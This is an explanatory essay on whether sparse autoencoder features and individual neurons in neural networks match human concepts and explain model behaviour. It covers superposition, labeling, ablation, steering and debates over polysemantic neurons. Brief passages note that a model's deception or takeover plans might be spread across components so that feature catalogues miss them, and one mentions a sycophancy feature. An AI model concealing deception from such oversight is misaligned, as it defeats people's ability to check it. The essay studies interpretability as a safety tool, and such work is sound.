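# Do the sparse features found inside neural networks match human concepts, and do they explain what a model does?

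## What a sparse feature is and four ways it could correspond to a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each step, so nobody has written down how a given network gets from input to output, and usually nobody knows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out from the network's internals. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal numbers into many components called features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers inspect the features and name them after what activates them, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or the Byzantine Empire.

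The names given to features are ordinary words for ordinary concepts. The network may work with the same concepts as people do for some features and not for others. Likewise, knowing which features are active may explain the network's behaviour in some cases and not in others. Checking this takes care, because a feature can correspond to a concept in at least four ways, and a feature that does so in one way may not do so in the rest.

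### More properties than neurons

At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for the input. Together they form a vector, and each coordinate of the vector is a neuron. You can picture the vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A language model computes such a vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Interpretability would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve and a third only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision networks come close to this. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Neurons in the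 brain may not be specific to one thing either. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Elhage and colleagues propose the superposition hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so each property has a direction in the space instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

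Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has two neurons and needs to store amounts of red, green and blue. It can do so with three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A colour is the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by its amount. Multiplying a point's coordinates by those of the red arrow and adding the results gives the reading for red, and the other two readings work the same way. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. The ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the red reading remains. Yellow, which is red plus green, gives 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so the ReLU leaves the right two colours at half their strength.

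The scheme fails when all three colours are present, because different sets of amounts can then land on the same point. Full red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), the same point as black. A dark red with the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with the amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two colours are ever present at once, every point corresponds to exactly one set of amounts. This condition is called sparsity, and it is plausible for real data, since a text about bridges is rarely also about meningitis and Byzantine art.

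A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In a simplified model with d neurons and n properties that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the properties that are on can be recovered with high probability if their expected number is at most on the order of d/log n and the directions are suitably spread out. Training can find such arrangements on its own, at least in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries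 over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder and its objective

If superposition is roughly right, the directions are there to be found, but nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching for one. Researchers run the network on a great deal of text, record its activation vectors at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

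Here b is a vector and each d is a direction, and both are the same for every input once training ends. Each z is a strength that depends on the input. One direction with its strength is a feature, and the full set of features is a dictionary. To calculate each strength, the SAE takes a learned weighted sum of the coordinates of x, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A feature therefore has a reading side, the weights that determine when it activates, and a writing side, the direction it adds to the total.

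Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small, averaged over the recorded vectors:

(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared distance measures how much of the original vector the reconstruction misses. On its own it would put no limit on how many features take part. The other term is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and it drives most strengths to exactly zero; the constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The directions must have a standard length, or the SAE could dodge the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, note. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest strengths.)

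Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model released in March 2024. The dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

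The connection between sparse features and concepts rests on a guess about the data, because the objective includes no term for concepts, words or people. A corpus touches on a vast number of concepts and a single sentence on very few, so a code that uses few components at a time might learn components that are concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give this as the motivation for the design in *Position*. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe earlier evidence for the guess in *From superposition to sparse codes*. When researchers converted ordinary word vectors into sparse ones, people's accuracy at spotting the word that did not belong in a group rose from 57% to 71%.

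But the guess can fail because of how the objective is calculated. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A person would want six features, but a dictionary with room to spare may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as red circle or red square. If the directions are perpendicular and of length one, the six-feature dictionary represents a red circle with two features of strength 1, for a total of 2. The nine-feature dictionary rebuilds the same vector perfectly with a single feature of strength √2, about 1.4. The penalty is therefore lower for the nine features, even though they no longer show that red squares and red circles share a colour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that,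 in the extreme, a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own feature.

### Labels, ablation and steering

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers collect the inputs on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for selected features, reading examples from the 20 texts with the highest activations. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the label. It receives texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and describes the difference. In a separate run, a language model can then predict from the label alone which texts activate the feature. The automated interpretability score measures how well it predicts them.

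Many labels obtained this way are what one would hope for, but others are odd. Peng and colleagues list "Meningitis symptoms" and "Rabbit" along with "Everything's bigger in Texas" and "Something that ends in 'it'".

Sharkey and colleagues list reasons for some suspicion of labels, even those that sound right. Readers bring their own expectations to the examples and may see a familiar idea where the network computes something else. In one experiment with the language model BERT, people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions often have plausible explanations. Readers who look only at the few examples that activate a feature most strongly also miss what activates it more weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, can activate weakly on other bridges.

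A deeper limitation is that even a correct label describes only when a feature activates, not what effect it has. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that because the SAE learned its features by rebuilding activations, the features inherit whatever roles those activations play in the network. A list of texts doesn't reveal those roles, so researchers have to intervene on the feature to find them. In ablation, the researcher sets a feature's strength to zero while the model runs, which amounts to subtracting its z times its d from the activation vector at that layer. Everything else is left alone, so any change later in the network is due to the feature's contribution. In steering, the researcher raises or lowers the strength and observes how the output changes.

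In their own experiment, Liu and Deng looked for features whose direction favours a coherent group of output words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". They ablated 100 of these features per layer in two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they ablated features of matched size that were active at the same position but favoured no such group. In 88 to 100% of the pairs, the coherent feature had the larger effect on the model's score for its top word. Median effects ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. So the coherent features do roughly what their words suggest. In the Gemma-2 models, however, only about a quarter of all features passed the test for a coherent group, though the exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. Some of the others may steer the model's attention from one token to another,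 which no output word would describe well.

### What having a concept involves

Someone who has the concept of a bridge can recognise a kind of bridge they have never seen. They can tell a bridge from a pier, which also stands on pillars in the water but does not reach the other side. They can also infer that if a bridge is closed, the traffic must go another way. These are different abilities, and testing one does not test the others.

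Research on SAEs mostly uses a narrower notion of a concept. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have and that can be described in words. This is a reasonable working definition, but it covers only how concepts sort inputs. The philosopher David Chalmers asks for more. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he treats concepts as the parts from which propositions are built, as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is part of the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Knowing the parts is not enough to know the proposition. From a log showing only that *kill* and *humans* are both active, a reader can't tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

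Chalmers also doubts that every well-behaved feature is a concept. His example is a Claude 3 Sonnet feature labeled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. Sycophancy seems to be a disposition or a character trait. A person can be a lifelong flatterer without having the concept of flattery, and a model can presumably be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The concept may also be active, for example because the model has an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the feature's activity does not show whether it is.

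### Four claims about a feature and a concept

The weakest claim is that a feature is *nameable*, meaning that a short description predicts when it activates. For example, Peng and colleagues list a feature labeled "A person named Katie or Kathryn" from an SAE trained on US congressional speeches. If the feature activates on speeches that mention someone with either name and not on the rest, it is nameable, even if no one had a use for that category before.

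A feature is *matching* if it activates on the instances of a concept that people actually have. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature activates. For example, a feature labeled "Arabic text" that matches the concept of the Arabic language should activate on Arabic throughout and stay off for Persian, which uses nearly the same script. If it activates on both, it may match the concept of the script instead. A nameable feature can still fail to match. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on words beginning with "e", except "elephant" (a failure known as absorption). This feature has a short, exact description, but the concept people have is words beginning with "e", which includes "elephant".

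A further claim is that a feature is *used*, meaning that the model relies on it as that concept. Matching the concept does not establish this, because activations can contain information that no later step uses. The Arabic feature could have perfect precision and recall even if ablating it did not change the model's Arabic at all.

The words "as that concept" also matter, because a feature can affect behaviour without being used as the concept. Chalmers recounts an example in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained classifiers to read the state of the board from the activations of a network trained to play Othello. They then edited the activations to turn a black tile on square e4 into a white one, and the network went on to make moves more appropriate to a white tile. The edit changed the behaviour in the way that a changed belief about the board would. (The directions came from classifiers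 rather than an SAE, but the standard of evidence is the same.) The sycophancy feature has an effect if steering it upwards makes a model gush. For the model to use it as the concept of sycophancy, the same feature should also matter when the model picks out the flatterer in a novel or explains why a courtier praises the king. Templeton and colleagues report features with some of this breadth, such as one kind that activates both on code with security holes and on prose that discusses them. But this is breadth in the inputs that activate a feature, which by itself is little evidence of how the model uses it.

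The most demanding claim is that a feature is *human-like*, which means that it relates to other features as the concept relates to other concepts in human thought. People group whales with dolphins and seals, despite their resemblance to sharks, and infer from "whale" that the animal breathes air. A human-like whale feature would have similar neighbours and support similar inferences. A model can use a concept correctly without having such a feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The network's internal representations function as numbers, since its correct answers depend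 on them, but they relate to one another differently from the way numbers do in human thought.

There is also some evidence that components can become easier to name without becoming more human-like. A 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, which Klindt and colleagues review, compared sparse word vectors with ordinary dense ones. On a test of interpretability with human judges, the sparse vectors scored 92%, against 46% for the dense ones. The two kinds did about equally well at predicting people's behaviour in experiments and their brain activity in a scanner.

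A network can use a feature that humans cannot name, so the claims do not form a strict hierarchy either. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on some chemical structure that no human yet understands. They therefore hesitate to define features as "human understandable concepts". They lean towards defining a feature as a property that any sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, whether or not humans understand it.

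### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the early excitement about SAEs came with the hope that a complete catalogue of nameable features would describe the whole model. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis. It assumes that everything the network computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning a person could state without reference to the rest of the network. If both assumptions held, one could in principle make a model safe by checking the catalogue for anything dangerous.

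Klindt and colleagues make the theoretical case for this kind of hope. They suppose that each input is produced by a modest number of hidden variables from a very large set, as "elephant" and "pink ball" might produce a picture. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify such inputs must represent those variables additively. In their example, adding the activations for an elephant to those for a pink ball gives a result close to the activations for a picture of both. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, then give the conditions under which a sparse code can recover the variables. This is a good argument for expecting *some* set of sparse variables, but it takes an extra assumption to conclude that people can interpret them. Klindt and colleagues mark that assumption as optional, and they acknowledge that positing such hidden variables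 at all is controversial.

Smith accepts that many properties have their own directions, but he objects to concluding that all of them do. The world has no fixed list of simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. Some useful components would also have no meaning that a person could work out from the inputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

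His more radical point, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. For example, a chess player's ability to move knights correctly could come from many small mechanisms working together, none of which represents the rule. Similarly, when DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after searching through many continuations, the reason for the preference may exist only in the search as a whole. If goals or deceit can be present in a model in this way, then the lack of a "deceit" feature in a catalogue of its features would not prove that the model does not deceive.

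This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that a catalogue of features is guaranteed to cover the whole model. As Smith says, it is a much weaker objection to individual findings, because a feature can be a good discovery even if the rest of the model is made of something else. Sharkey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the assumption about directions. They find good support for the weak version, that some concepts have directions, and cite work showing that the strong version, that all concepts do, is false for some models.

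Existing dictionaries are far from complete. Only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own features in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete. What SAEs leave out also affects a model's performance. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

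## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Researchers turned to sparse features because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which treated individual neurons as the building blocks for understanding InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, became the standard example of these "polysemantic" neurons. A 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, quotes the original description, in which the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

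Cats and cars seem unrelated, so training appeared to have made one neuron respond to two separate concepts. Superposition was a possible explanation, and researchers could try to separate the two concepts with sparse autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people behind the example, argues that he and his colleagues misread the neuron, and that much of the field gave up on neurons because of similar mistakes. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an AI startup that does interpretability research.

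### A V shape

Cammarata had looked at the neuron's images hundreds of times. According to his account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he then spent a few seconds wondering what *one* thing they might show and saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes.

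Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. This helps because people tend to name pictures with nouns. Someone without a word for "red" might describe a neuron that responds to red as one for tomatoes and fire engines.

If Cammarata is right, the neuron can be named after all, and it may match a human concept, since anyone can recognise a V. But few people would group a cat's face, a pool table and a bullet train together, so the neuron is hardly more human-like. The V shape also doesn't show how the network uses the neuron. Later layers might use its output as information about Vs as such, or as one of many signs that there is a cat or a car.

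According to Head Topics, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. A pure V detector should respond to two pencil lines that meet at a point, but a neuron that responds to cats and cars by their V shape might also need other features, such as fur or a headlight.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Other neurons respond to things that have no common property. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Each extension makes sense given the one before, but "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated to someone who saw only those two in the finished network.

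Superposition would also put unrelated things in one neuron, but only because they seldom occur together. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so you learn almost nothing from two things sharing a neuron. Under recursive generalization, however, sharing a neuron means that training got from one thing to the other by steps a person can follow.

This difference lets us test the two explanations. If a neuron grew by recursive generalization, the intermediate steps should appear during training in the right order. A response that appeared with no link to earlier ones would count against recursive generalization. Cammarata says that he can now watch neurons grow during training and that the idea holds up everywhere he has looked.

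If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, small networks should have the strangest mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones just have coarser neurons. For example, a smaller version has one neuron for cars in general where a larger version has several for particular kinds of car. He attributes the original network's incoherent last layer to its architecture. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

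He also says that the direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was thin. It consisted of a single circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

These results, if other researchers can reproduce them, are good evidence against superposition as the explanation for this network. They don't rule out superposition in general, because Elhage and colleagues' tiny network learned to store five properties in two dimensions. Training can therefore produce superposition under some conditions, but neither result shows how often those conditions hold in a large language model.

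### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata also estimates, from preliminary audits of the large open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Neurons in recent language models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs may mark different things. Suppose a neuron is positive for cooking and negative for contract law. It counts as two poles with one job each, although most people would say it has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9).

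Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He reckons that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

The 1.7%, 70% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show progress along one scale. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that an automated method could interpret with the tools of 2023, by the project's most generous measure. The 70% is a judgement about how many meanings a neuron has, made with newer tools. The 90% is a share of poles in another model. thezvi, who is broadly impressed by the essay, also warns that there was no like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

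The GPT-2 XL percentages depend far more on what counts as one meaning than on the sample size. With 500 neurons, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Cammarata explains in a footnote that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. He adds that he would have left the percentages out, but early readers felt lost without a rough number.

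*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. Cammarata is a co-author, but the team studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and makes a more careful claim. They trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then sort its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons have a single mode, or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes.

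### What would count against a label

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the essay's standard for a single meaning too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is hard to settle because two people could agree about every activation of a neuron and still disagree about how many meanings it has. The "iy" neuron, for example, has one meaning if a chain of sensible extensions counts as one, but at least two if everything it responds to must share a common property.

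Tigges and colleagues come closest to a reply in the companion paper. They grant that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept, so they study the neuron's role in the network first and the similarity of the texts second. Cammarata goes further in his own essay, writing that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it only means that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

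He has a point that people may call a neuron "polysemantic" because they lack imagination, but his own labels, such as "V shape", may come from too much of it. Any two pictures have something in common. A cat's face and the front of a car also both have two round, shiny things side by side, the eyes and the headlights. If people can keep looking until they find a description that fits, they will eventually find a single meaning for every neuron.

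The pool table and the flames do favour the V, since neither has eyes or headlights. But they count for less if Cammarata had them in view when he came up with the V. A label earns more trust by predicting what nobody has looked at yet, and a blind test could check this. One person fixes the wording of the label and of its rivals. Another, who has never seen the neuron's activations, collects new images on which the labels disagree. A third predicts from each label alone how strongly the neuron will respond to each image, and only then does anyone run the network. For 4e:55, the images might include these:

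| New image | "V shape" | "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" | "two eyes or headlights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open pair of scissors | active | inactive | inactive |
| The round, flat face of a Persian cat | inactive | active | active |
| A cat's legs, straight and parallel | inactive | active | inactive |
| Binoculars seen from the front | inactive | inactive | active |

The V label would be in doubt if the scissors had no effect, or if the Persian cat activated the neuron as strongly as a cat with a narrow, pointed face. Defenders of the label could add an exception, but unless it improved predictions on another set of new images, it would only describe past failures.

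The wording of the label also matters. Hindustan Times says the neuron identifies pointy objects and reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face. Dobermanns have long, tapering muzzles, so many people given only the word "pointy" would have predicted that it would. "V-shaped" may predict the neuron's responses better, but the test would have to show that.

One of Cammarata's examples from a language model comes closer to passing such a test. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that mostly fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. Cammarata could not choose what the addresses would decode to, so he had much less freedom than someone who searches photographs for a common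 shape. It would still help to know how often other addresses of that length contain "pr" when decoded.

Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions more systematically. A language model given only a neuron's description can tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions are therefore informative, but a label that is too broad could also do well on this test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, the label "American states" would separate most of the passages that activate it from random text. A harder test would include passages about Utah, which the label also fits.

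Tigges and colleagues also put the descriptions through two harder tests. In the first, the language model could use the description alone to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. A wrong description would probably fail this test, but a partial one might pass, because a single strong trigger is enough. In the second, they ablated neurons and substituted activations that the language model had simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the ablation damage that a substitute could have repaired.

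### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can pass a blind test on one collection of inputs and fail on another. The BERT experiment illustrates this risk, because the same direction seemed to mean different things in different collections of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called this effect an interpretability illusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists it among the findings that drove researchers away from neurons.

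The cat-and-car neuron could produce such an illusion. Someone who searched a collection of pet photographs for its strongest activations would probably label it "cat faces", while someone who searched traffic photographs would label it "fronts of cars". Each label would also do well on new photographs from the same collection, so some of the new images in the blind test have to come from a different source. The same goes for the features of a sparse autoencoder, because their labels also come from examples in a particular body of text.

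The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to the two Goodfire texts by recalling that people originally wanted interpretability because language models can do new and harmful things in situations their training data did not cover. A label that researchers have checked only on ordinary text is least reliable in those situations.

Researchers can check their interpretation of a neuron by looking at what it adds to the output as well as at the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the answer. This links two topics that otherwise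 look as unrelated as cats and cars. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret a neuron's effect on a particular text. But some neurons could still be polysemantic, adding one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

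### Tracing behaviour through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that it does not take far more neurons than sparse features to account for a piece of behaviour. If it did, neurons could be a poor replacement for sparse features even if their meanings were clear. The main task they gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They looked for a small set of components, called a circuit, that is responsible for the choice. To check a candidate circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They then replaced the circuit itself, which should make the preference disappear.

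Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because of where researchers measured them. Each layer of the model has a block called an MLP that computes a long list of numbers and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A matrix then mixes the results into a shorter list. Researchers had used the shorter list, where no single coordinate has a special role. Arora and colleagues used the numbers before the mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating how much each neuron contributes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly all of the behaviour, which made them comparable to features from a sparse autoencoder. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

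This removes one reason for preferring features, but it concerns how many components one needs, not whether they match concepts. Arora and colleagues address that second question in a case study where the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. By hand, they selected 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

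So the groups have roughly the effects their names suggest, but the labels of the individual neurons fit less well. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a label referring mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is labeled "words ending in 'un'". The 23 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of those the method picked out.

Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that such selections may help researchers understand some of what a neuron does without guaranteeing a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron separately would not reveal this, and there are vastly more combinations of neurons than individual neurons.

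Cammarata is more hopeful because he thinks that understanding one part of a network makes the others easier to understand, as each answer in a crossword narrows down the rest. This effect might be most of what researchers need, though he calls that idea highly speculative. Others doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

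Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of their model's neuron activations to zero on each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed to keep the error within the same rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. inneratom-ai is a newcomer to the forum LessWrong and published these counts in a first post there, with a test of Cammarata's 90% still to follow. If the counts are right, and only 3% of those neurons resist explanation, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, the largest Gemma 3 model would still use more than 8,000 unexplained neurons on every token.

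## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and what steering shows

The best-known evidence that a sparse feature corresponds to a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set its strength to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. A label like "V shape" rests on someone's reading of a set of examples. The evidence here seems to go further, because the model's behaviour changed in a way that fits the feature's label.

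Later researchers found that what activates a feature often doesn't match what the feature causes the model to do, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature may not be the model's concept of the bridge.

### What activates the feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues presented it with three others, which they chose because their meaning looked straightforward, and they say the four are not representative of features in general. Essentially all of the texts that activate the bridge feature most strongly refer to the bridge.

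To check the Golden Gate Bridge label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, rate how well it fit about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the label was unrelated to the text, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the words on which the feature was active. The strongest activations all fit the label very well. Weaker ones also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

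Whether the weak activations count against the label depends on their cause. A feature's strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is the topic, or how closely the topic relates to the bridge. Either way, the feature could still match the concept, since people also find some cases clearer than others. But Templeton and colleagues also consider that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, that overlapping directions may interfere with one another, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They do not establish which explanation is correct. They are less concerned about weak activations because strong ones affect the model most.

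The feature also responds to the bridge in other languages. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. So the feature does not simply detect the English words "Golden Gate".

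"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examines which features have directions similar to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to it, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still. People can group the bridge with Alcatraz as a sight or with the Brooklyn Bridge as a bridge, and the neighbours described in the paper mostly reflect the first of these human groupings.

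### Precision and recall

Opus rated only texts on which the feature was active. The ratings can therefore show how often the feature activates on texts that aren't about the bridge, but not how often it fails to activate on texts about the bridge.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a corpus, and 950 of them are about the bridge. Its precision is 950/1,000, or 95%. If the corpus contains 5,000 passages about the bridge, its recall is 950/5,000, or 19%. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature would call it an excellent bridge feature, because they wouldn't see the 4,050 bridge passages it misses.

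A feature can also activate on text unrelated to its label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that is labeled as relating to climate change but is active on almost 97% of all tokens. Even if it never misses a mention of climate change, its precision must be very low.

Low recall limits what researchers can learn from a feature. If they ablate the bridge feature and the model still answers a question about the bridge, this may only mean that the feature was already inactive.

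Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring recall, which they call sensitivity, rigorously. Texts about a concept are hard to collect without bias, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label. They offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is nearly the easiest mention of the bridge to detect. A description of the drive north from San Francisco to Sausalito that never names the bridge would be a harder test.

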